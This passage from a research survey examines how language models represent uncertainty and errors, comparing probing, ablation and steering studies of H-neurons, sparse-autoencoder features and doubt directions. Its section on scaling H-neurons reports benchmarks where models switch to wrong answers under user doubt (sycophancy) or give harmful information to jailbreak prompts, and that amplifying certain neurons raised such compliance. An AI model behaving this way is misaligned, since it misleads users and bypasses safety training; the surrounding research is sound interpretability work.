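Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points in Llama, for a feature in the last layer, and by up to 8.7 points in Gemma. Patel and colleagues' description of these features as essential fits only some of them. In Llama, suppressing 63 of the 160 tested features together changed accuracy little and lowered entropy by 0.38.

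Of the 137 pure incorrectness features that Patel and colleagues tested one at a time in Llama, 68% produced almost no change in accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. They conclude that the model has features that track its errors without affecting its answers. A simpler explanation is that many of these features barely track errors, since a classifier trained on them predicted correctness at close to chance. Patel and colleagues argue, however, that the extreme quarters isolate the clearest examples of the group, so its lack of effect doesn't result from where they set the cutoffs.

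They discarded any mixed feature whose suppression lowered accuracy or failed to lower entropy on the discovery questions, then suppressed the rest together on the held-out questions.

| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random features, screened the same way | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
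| Selected mixed features | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama's gain of 1.1 points is about 77 questions out of 7,021, and Gemma's is about 14. The screening matters a lot, since accuracy fell by 10.8 points when Patel and colleagues selected mixed features only for lowering entropy.

Llama's entropy over the options fell by 75%, while its error rate fell only from 38.1% to 37.0%. Uncertainty and error are therefore not the same thing, because uncertainty can mostly disappear from the output while errors remain.

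The model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output, was still the best predictor of error in this experiment. Its AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.787 for three mixed features from layer 18 of Llama. A probe for errors on MMLU could therefore plausibly rely on uncertainty.

The same mixed features also worked on two other tests without being reselected. In Llama, accuracy rose by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.70 on RACE, and entropy fell by about 0.5 on both. The features transferred from mixed exam questions to school science and reading comprehension, so they are not tied to one dataset. However, all three tests are multiple choice, and features that spread probability over the option letters would transfer between them whatever the subject.

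### Interventions that move accuracy and uncertainty together

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *SCIURus*. They propose that a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network that produce its answers.

They asked each of eight models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, every question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a logistic probe to predict this share from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. If the model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe's output should be 0.47.

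Their main experiment used causal tracing, which has three steps. They ran a question normally, ran it again with the subject's name blanked out (for example, "Google Street View"), and then repeated the damaged run while restoring the original activation at one location. Let $m$ be the probability of the correct first token and $p$ the probe's output. If answering and uncertainty share machinery, a restoration should repair both by the same proportion:

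$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This rule accounted for more than 60% of the variation in $m_{\text{restored}}$ in most cases on a sample of 100 factual questions. Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention or feed-forward layers. The change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but typically accounted for only a third of the variation.

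The researchers' measure of uncertainty is expected accuracy, since they trained the probe to predict the share of right answers. They also had to leave out questions on which the model gave the right answer almost no probability, because there was no correct answer to trace. On those questions the model is confidently wrong, so its uncertainty and its accuracy are both low. In some of the cases they inspected, the probe was confidently wrong as well, and they suggest that it may have been following the path that led to the model's wrong answer. If so, the probe tracks how strongly the model settles on an answer, right or wrong.

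Both studies can be right because they intervened at very different scales. Patel and colleagues suppressed 55 of about a million SAE features in Llama, while Teplica and colleagues removed entire layers. Suppose the early layers retrieve what a model has stored about a person, and later layers use it both to choose an answer and to set the level of uncertainty. Removing an early layer would then damage both the answer and the uncertainty signal, while removing a few of the later uncertainty features would change only the uncertainty.

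Patel and colleagues' results also contain some evidence of sharing. Removing a feature that their procedure labels pure uncertainty lowers accuracy by 10 points, so the feature is also helping to produce answers.

### Doubt within a single dataset

In *Semantic Entropy Neurons* (2024), Han, Kossen and colleagues looked for uncertainty directly, without starting from errors. They trained L1 probes to predict semantic uncertainty, much as Gao and colleagues later did for hallucination. A very small set of neurons predicted it as well as all the neurons did, and intervening on them changed the semantic uncertainty of the answers. Comparing such neurons with H-neurons in the same model would show how much the two sets overlap.

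Harshavardhan's study of rival features also grouped questions by the model's uncertainty. He sampled 20 answers to each PopQA question and computed the entropy of their first words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. He compared 200 questions above 0.7 with 200 below 0.5. He measured rivalry between SAE features as the 5th percentile of all pairwise feature correlations, so a more negative value means that some features tend more strongly to exclude each other.

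Rivalry was significantly stronger on the high-entropy questions at two of the 13 layers he tested, layers 0 and 12. He takes the layer 0 result to mean that uncertainty is present before any attention or feed-forward processing. The layer 12 result is more credible, because at layer 0 the vector at the last token depends only on which token it is, so a difference there would have to come from how the questions end.

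To test whether rivalry affects the output, he steered the model along the difference between two rival features. This changed 20% of the answers, compared with 14% for random directions, and changed more answers than random directions did for 15 of 20 pairs. However, he steered at layer 10, where the difference in rivalry was not statistically significant, and a changed answer could be better or worse. A rivalry score for each question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

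### Expressing doubt

Expressing doubt may work the same way across domains even if detecting errors does not. A model needs only a few phrases, such as "perhaps" and "I don't know", to express doubt about any subject, but it may need to know some case law to recognise a mistake about case law.

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B that corresponds to expressed doubt. A larger model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. They then took the average activation at the end of the question for the most hesitant answers and subtracted the average for the most assertive ones. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were very similar. Adding the TriviaQA direction also made answers to the other two datasets more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive, though Qwen responded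 much less than the other models.

The correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty was moderate at best on most of the datasets:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Part of the mismatch between semantic and verbal uncertainty comes from how semantic uncertainty is measured. If a model declines a question every time, all its answers have the same meaning and the entropy is zero, although its verbal uncertainty is as high as possible. Llama 3.1 8B declined 42.8% of the PopQA questions, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.05. Other mismatches are real, since many wrong answers combined high semantic uncertainty with assertive wording.

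Using verbal and semantic uncertainty together detected hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone in all nine pairings of the three smaller models with three datasets. The gain was tiny for Llama on TriviaQA (0.792 to 0.797) and large for Qwen on PopQA (0.534 to 0.754). Refusals do not count as hallucinations in this study, so verbal uncertainty may help partly by identifying refusals.

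Ji and colleagues also steered each doubtful answer in proportion to the gap between its semantic and verbal uncertainty, which cut confident hallucinations by about 30% on average. Llama 3.1 8B became more hesitant but not more accurate, with refusals rising from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers falling from 48.5% to 46.4%. Steering with random vectors achieved most of the reduction on TriviaQA but much less of it on NQ-Open, where the hallucination rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the doubt direction.

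TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA contain only short factual questions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of questions. They used only mathematics problems to build a direction for stated confidence, contrasting prompts that led the model to report high or low confidence on the same problem. Adding the direction to Llama 3.1 8B raised its average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 24% to 77%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 6%. The effect was about as large on MMLU and TruthfulQA. It was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where adding the direction raised the TriviaQA average from 59% to 64% and subtracting it lowered the average to 53%.

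Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. The probe's direction had a cosine of less than 0.04 with the direction for stated confidence. They conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances but fails to report it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the same problem a "readout failure", citing AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for internal probes on items where stated confidence is near chance. The near-zero cosine is weaker support than it seems, because it is an ordinary cosine and the two probes were trained on different prompts. Miao and Ungar also did not report whether the accuracy direction carries over from mathematics to other subjects.

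A model's stated confidence may draw on more information than the spread of probability over its possible answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B gathers information about its confidence at the line break just after its answer, before any request for a rating. Activations there accounted for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for 10%. Replacing the activation at that token with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. The pattern held on trivia, mathematics and MMLU, which suggests a common mechanism, though the direction in activation space may differ between them.

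Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing doubt in Qwen3-4B. They used short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one. Asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. They selected 20 transcoder features that were more active on such stories and pushed the model toward "might" or "could". A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

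Zeroing these 20 features made the model drop its hedges on every story it had previously hedged correctly, while zeroing random features had almost no effect. Tripling the 20 features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. When the model could instead express doubt by answering "I don't know", tripling them raised its accuracy on the stories that called for doubt from 72.7% to 82.7%. The features also helped in Italian and Chinese, but they corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings.

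Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on stories the model had got wrong, so these gains don't measure how often boosting would make the model doubt things it should be sure of. The stories also call for doubt because the text does not settle the question. A model that invents a date lacks a fact, and it may represent that differently.

These results make it likely that expressing doubt relies on fewer, more widely shared features than detecting errors does. The comparison is imperfect because most of the evidence on expression comes from steering, while most of the evidence on errors comes from testing probes on new domains. Steering along a direction can make a model's wording more hesitant in every domain even if the direction's natural activity does not reliably indicate doubt in every domain. None of the steering studies reports separate results for law or code.

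### Sorting doubt by its cause

Doubt could also divide by cause rather than subject. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) defined four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They collected words for doubt and certainty in each category and found the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce each word later. They then subtracted the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction to get one direction per category.

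Braun and colleagues then adjusted the four directions to be perpendicular, so their independence comes from the method. Better evidence that models distinguish the categories comes from pairs of prompts that induced one kind of doubt without naming it. Translating the difference in activations into vocabulary gave fitting words, such as "controversial" for conflicting evidence. Adding a category's direction could also make a model hesitate on simple questions.

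The score for a whole answer combines the strength of these directions at the end of the model's reasoning with the model's average next-token entropy. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA, olympiad mathematics and graduate-level questions. We compared answers of similar length because length alone had an AUROC of 0.686. This correction reduced it to 0.524.

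| Model | Entropy alone | Doubt directions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The directions come from vocabulary, not labelled errors, so they cannot have picked up quirks of a particular dataset. An AUROC of about 0.67 is good evidence for a modest doubt signal that is useful across quite different kinds of question. It is well above the 0.563 that Vaddi and Vaddi's probes averaged across domains, although the models here are larger and the averages may hide weak results on individual benchmarks. Braun and colleagues do not sort errors by subject, so we still don't know whether ambiguity is a more common cause of doubt in law than in biology.

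### Sorting errors by type

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations. When a model answered a question wrongly, they asked it again with up to 30 paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion", because the model could reach the knowledge but did not use it. If none did and the model sometimes admitted doubt, they labelled the question "expressed uncertainty". If the model was wrong every time and never admitted doubt, they called the error a "confabulation".

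They applied these labels to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions, once with ordinary instructions and once with an instruction that invited "I don't know". The table also gives the average score from seven uncertainty-based hallucination detectors, where a higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

| Type | Share, ordinary instructions | Share, doubt invited | Detector score, ordinary | Detector score, doubt invited |
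|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Inviting the model to express doubt turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty, so a model may be uncertain even when it answers assertively. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that already expressed doubt, and they missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation. Scores varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the differences between types are only suggestive.

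The most useful signal depended on the type of error. Methods that read the wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods based on internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Methods that check consistency between samples were best at correcting semantic illusions. Each group contained only a few methods.

Studies train their probes on different mixtures of these error types. Gao and colleagues required ten wrong answers out of ten, which excludes any semantic illusion that repeated sampling would correct, and they also left out admissions of ignorance. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as errors, so their wrong answers include expressions of uncertainty. Vaddi and Vaddi compared answers with an answer key, so all three types could be present, in proportions that may differ between trivia, law and code. A probe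 tuned to the mixture in one domain could then fail in another even if each type of error had the same signal in both.

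## What ablation and steering show

Ablation tests whether the model uses a signal, which transfer scores cannot show. In a full test, researchers ablate the neurons or directions that predict errors in domain A and measure how much the error rate changes in A and in an unrelated domain B. They then repeat the test with those that predict errors in B. Ablating domain-specific neurons or directions should change the error rate only in their own domain, while ablating general ones should change it in both.

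The reverse ablation helps distinguish two explanations for a one-sided result. Suppose ablating A's neurons changes the error rate by 10 points in A and not at all in B. B may not depend on A's neurons, or errors in B may be hard to change by any means. If ablating B's neurons then changes the error rate by 10 points in B and not at all in A, errors in B can be changed, and the two domains depend on different neurons.

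Three groups have intervened on H-neurons, and only Vaddi and Vaddi compared domains.

### Scaling H-neurons to change compliance

To test their idea that H-neurons encode a disposition to comply, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models and measured how often the models complied on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts as compliance |
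|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing invented information | Choosing the answer the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | A user who doubts the model's right answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request in a prompt written to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

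Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, compliance rose by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones between full suppression and tripling. But some models complied less at intermediate factors on FalseQA and Jailbreak, and Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues think that strong scaling may push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

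These results give the general view some support, because neurons identified using trivia questions also affected behaviour unrelated to trivia. The sycophancy benchmark includes mathematics problems, so a breakdown by subject would come close to a cross-domain test, but the paper reports only combined rates.

The paper describes no comparison with scaling randomly chosen neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model, whichever neurons are scaled. On FaithEval, for instance, the compliant answer is the one the passage supports, so any damage to reading comprehension would look like reduced compliance.

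None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model recalls a fact wrongly. FalseQA comes closest, since a model that accepts a false premise usually then invents details. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

### The cross-domain test

Vaddi and Vaddi measured wrong answers directly. In Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they multiplied the activations of the top-ranked H-neurons for each of six domains by factors between 0 and 3. They asked the models 200 new questions per domain and applied the same scaling to random neurons for comparison.

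| Change to the H-neurons | Change in hallucination rate, same domain | Change in hallucination rate, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated (factor 0) | +0.19 points | +0.01 points |
| Tripled (factor 3) | −0.06 points | −0.42 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The within-domain change from ablation amounts to about 7 of 3,600 answers (three models, six domains and 200 questions each). If these neurons caused errors, ablating them should lower the hallucination rate and tripling them should raise it, but the changes went in the opposite direction.

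The cross-domain result therefore can't settle the dispute, because ablating the neurons had no detectable effect even in their own domain.

The figures for other domains are also averages over 30 pairs of domains, so increases in some pairs could cancel decreases in others. This is plausible because some transferred probes ranked answers backwards. Vaddi and Vaddi warn for the same reason that suppressing the wrong neurons could make hallucination worse, but they found no sign of this in their experiment.

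They conclude that H-neurons indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least when they make up less than 0.1% of all neurons, and suggest that the tendency to hallucinate is spread over many redundant neurons.

### Suppression that lowered accuracy

Cavus and colleagues did find significant effects. They scaled the H-neurons of two models by 0, 1 and 2 and measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds. The table's last column gives the accuracy they report for an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

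| Model and questions | H-neurons | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing neurons that cause errors should raise accuracy, but suppressing the H-neurons lowered it by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues still take this as confirmation that H-neurons control hallucination. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, so the models may work best unmodified.

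The comparison with random neurons is also less favourable than the paper suggests. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of suppressing H-neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the H-neurons' effect. The significance test compared the suppressed model with the unchanged one, so it doesn't show that H-neurons matter more than random neurons. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether suppression damaged the models' general abilities, and they acknowledge that such damage could explain the result.

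The experiment also tested each set of neurons only on the dataset it came from, so it provides no evidence about whether domains share a signal.

### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons scaled | Positive weights only | Top-ranked in each domain | Any non-zero weight |
| Outcome measured | Compliance | Rate of wrong answers | Accuracy |
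| Random neurons tested | None described | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of suppression | Less compliance | None detectable | Slightly lower accuracy |

Differences in the outcome measured could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and invents answers to the other 50, and that suppressing its H-neurons makes it decline 10 of the questions it would have got wrong and 2 of those it would have got right. Hallucinations fall from 50 to 40, as Gao and colleagues would predict, while accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, about as much as in Gemma. Refusals and invented answers both count as incorrect, so accuracy doesn't show whether a model has become more willing to admit ignorance. In several of Vaddi and Vaddi's domains, the model must choose an option or a label, which leaves it little room to decline.

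They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token, so an intervention changes the output only if it changes which token is most likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.45, and ablation moves these to 0.33 and 0.42. The model still gives the wrong answer, even though the right one has become more likely.

The sign of a neuron's weight also matters, because neurons with positive weights contribute more on wrong answers and those with negative weights contribute more on right answers. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, but Cavus and colleagues counted every neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-neuron. If their nine neurons in Gemma included some with negative weights, suppression would have removed activity associated with right answers.

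A positive weight doesn't show that a neuron pushes the model toward errors. A neuron that helps retrieve rare names could get a positive weight because the model makes more mistakes about obscure people, and suppressing that neuron would make the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues partly avoided this by tuning the penalty to leave out neurons the model needs. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty, which makes a drop in accuracy more likely.

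They suggest that their effects are smaller than the original ones partly because they scaled so few neurons. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues selected about 9 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (0.02 per thousand), and that model belongs to the group of smaller models in which compliance rose fastest on average.

### Null results and redundancy

When many neurons carry the same signal, it is easy to detect and hard to remove. Suppose 1,000 neurons each carry the same error signal plus independent noise with a variance of 0.43, and later layers respond to their sum. The signal averages 2 units higher on wrong answers than on right ones and has a variance of 1 within each group. Any two neurons then have a correlation of about 0.7 within each group, the level at which Cavus and colleagues begin to worry about redundancy.

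| Neurons used | AUROC of a probe on these neurons | Share of the signal that ablating them removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.917 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.921 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.921 | 100% |

A probe using ten neurons is almost as good as one using all 1,000, but ablating those ten removes only 1% of the signal that later layers receive. If removing the whole signal would cut the hallucination rate by 20 points, and the effect is proportional, ablating ten neurons would cut it by 0.2 points. Vaddi and Vaddi could not distinguish a change of about that size from zero.

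A null result here rules out a bottleneck, meaning a small set of neurons on which the model's errors depend. It doesn't show whether the signal causes errors or whether domains share it, because the results would be the same whether the signal existed only in law or in every domain.

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues suggest instead that a few neurons cause hallucination and many others downstream merely reflect their state. A probe could then select some of the downstream neurons, and ablating those would change nothing. If so, some small set of neurons would control errors, which would not be true under the redundancy account.

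In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that the signal for wrong answers is redundant across neurons. They tested three medical language models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of medical questions. A probe on the neurons of one layer, read just before the model began its answer, detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Probes trained on 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, about 4% of it, scored at most 0.007 lower. Carefully selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50.

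They then tried to control the signal in the layer where detection worked best. They steered the neurons with the highest contribution scores, and also steered along the direction of greatest variance and the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They compared these with random neurons and unrelated directions.

Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, just includes zero. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more or less likely. After correction for multiple testing, targeted steering did not significantly outperform the controls in any of the 16 pairings of model and dataset.

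Some of those pairings had so few wrong answers that they could hardly have produced a positive result. Llama got only 89 questions wrong in one of the datasets, which leaves about 18 wrong answers in the fifth of the data used for testing. Vankadaru and colleagues consider the null result most reliable on the two sets of exam questions, where most models gave thousands of wrong answers.

The experiment also steered along whole directions, which combine many neurons, so redundancy among neurons doesn't fully explain this null result. Later layers may rebuild the signal, or the model may not use it to choose its answer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it changed one layer at a time.

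In the same study, a probe trained on Llama with questions about medical research papers scored 0.834 on new questions of that kind but 0.555 on medical entrance exam questions. Neurons found using one medical dataset may therefore be specific to that dataset rather than to medicine, and a cross-domain ablation test would need at least two datasets per domain to distinguish these possibilities.

### Steering that changes answers without correcting them

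An intervention can also change a model's answers substantially without making them more accurate. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied what he calls overthinking in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model answers a medical exam question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another after a long chain of reasoning. These errors resemble the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues described. They are not hallucinations in the usual sense, because the model evidently has the knowledge.

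A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, where always guessing the more common class gives 66.7%. Liu then tested 29 fixed-direction steering setups on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, the strength, the number of layers and the number of directions used at once. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering against specific kinds of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4.

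| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering against the specific kind of failure | −0.2 points |
| Steering along the direction shared by all kinds of failure | −12.1 points |
| Ablating the overthinking direction | −3.6 points |
| Ablating a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 points |
| A small neural network trained to correct the activations | +2.8 points |

Weak steering doesn't explain the null result. Liu examined the answers under three of the conditions and found that between 38% and 56% had changed. A control experiment that steered along a refusal direction worked as intended, so the method was sound.

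Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for reasoning. About 88% of it lies along a direction that separates right answers from errors of every kind, whereas the refusal direction barely overlaps with that direction. Pushing along the shared direction, toward the average right answer, did the most damage. He also accepts a simpler explanation, that the overthinking direction is itself part of correct reasoning. The neural network's gain suggests that a flexible enough intervention can partly separate overthinking from correct reasoning, although it corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong.

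He repeated part of the experiment on 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Targeted steering again made no difference, and steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. The general view predicts damage in both domains, but so would disrupting something that all reasoning depends on, even if it had nothing to do with the causes of error.

Sparse autoencoder features can show the same gap between detection and control. A paper at an ICML 2026 workshop describes a single feature with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering it did not make the model better at refusing. One feature carries only part of what the model represents, so this result raises the same doubts about redundancy as the H-neuron experiments.

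### Steering along general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues compared general and domain-specific directions in a single experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each right answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer:

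$$\mathrm{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+\mid q) - \log P(a^-\mid q)$$

This measure detects small shifts in probability that would not change the model's output. In the earlier example, it rises by 0.16 when the probabilities move from 0.30 and 0.45 to 0.33 and 0.42.

The directions came from Stratified INLP, which removes shared directions before finding specific ones. Ying and colleagues added each direction at layer 15, with the sign that should make the model more truthful.

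| Direction | Average change in diff | Change when the model was already most confident in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific (average of 14) | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

These changes are small. If the right answer was four times as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 makes it 4.2 times as likely, and −0.07 makes it 3.7 times as likely. The effect was close to zero on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which matter most for hallucination. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely rather than the right one more likely.

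Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that controlling it requires specific ones. They suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific directions, and that the model may not use this sum even though a probe can read it.

Their general direction is not a clean test of this, because the data used to find it included sycophantic lying, so it mixes factual truth with a tendency to agree with the user. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score more than the general one did, so the sycophancy component could account for the general direction's poor result. A general direction built only from factual domains might do better. The experiment also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

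The steering experiment also doesn't show that specific directions work only in their own domain. The 14 directions came from the five types of truth, sycophancy and several sets of factual statements, and Ying and colleagues tested them all on factual questions. Most of them helped. If these included the directions for fictional or logical truth, those directions influenced behaviour outside their own domain, even though probes along them did little better than chance there. Settling this would require steering along each direction in each domain.

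### Where interventions did change behaviour

Removing a direction from the residual stream affects everything that neurons wrote along it up to that layer, so redundancy is less of an obstacle. Lee and colleagues took the direction from the average true text to the average false text in TruthfulQA and projected it out of layer 18 of Qwen 2.5 7B. The model then did better at picking the true answer from a list of options. Strengthening the direction made it do worse, and the paper includes ten random directions for comparison. These opposite effects are better causal evidence than any of the H-neuron experiments on factual errors provide.

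The result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the paper gives the size of the effect only in a plot. The test also involves ready-made answers. Since the direction failed to detect errors in the model's own answers, removing it may not reduce errors when the model writes freely.

Their geometry suggests what a cross-domain version would find. The directions for TruthfulQA and FaithDial have a cosine similarity $c$ of about 0.14. Projecting out the first leaves a fraction

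$$\sqrt{1-c^2} = \sqrt{1-0.14^2} \approx 0.99$$

of the length of the second. Removing TruthfulQA's direction would therefore leave the difference between true and false replies in FaithDial almost intact, as separate signals would predict. It could still change the model's behaviour on FaithDial, because a small component along a direction that later layers depend on can matter more than its length suggests.

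*Where Confabulation Lives* (2025), which studies invented facts about entities the model knows nothing about, also reports that steering changed the model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues successfully steered refusals, and Mazzaccara and colleagues successfully steered hedges. In these cases, the model only had to switch between behaviours it already had, such as answering, declining and hedging.

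Correcting a wrong answer is harder, because the model may lack the fact and steering can't supply it. This may be why interventions scored by accuracy mostly achieve little, including Patel and colleagues' suppression of uncertainty-related features. Lee and colleagues' success is consistent with this explanation, since their model only had to choose between answers it was given. The explanation doesn't fit the workshop paper, where steering failed even though models can already refuse.
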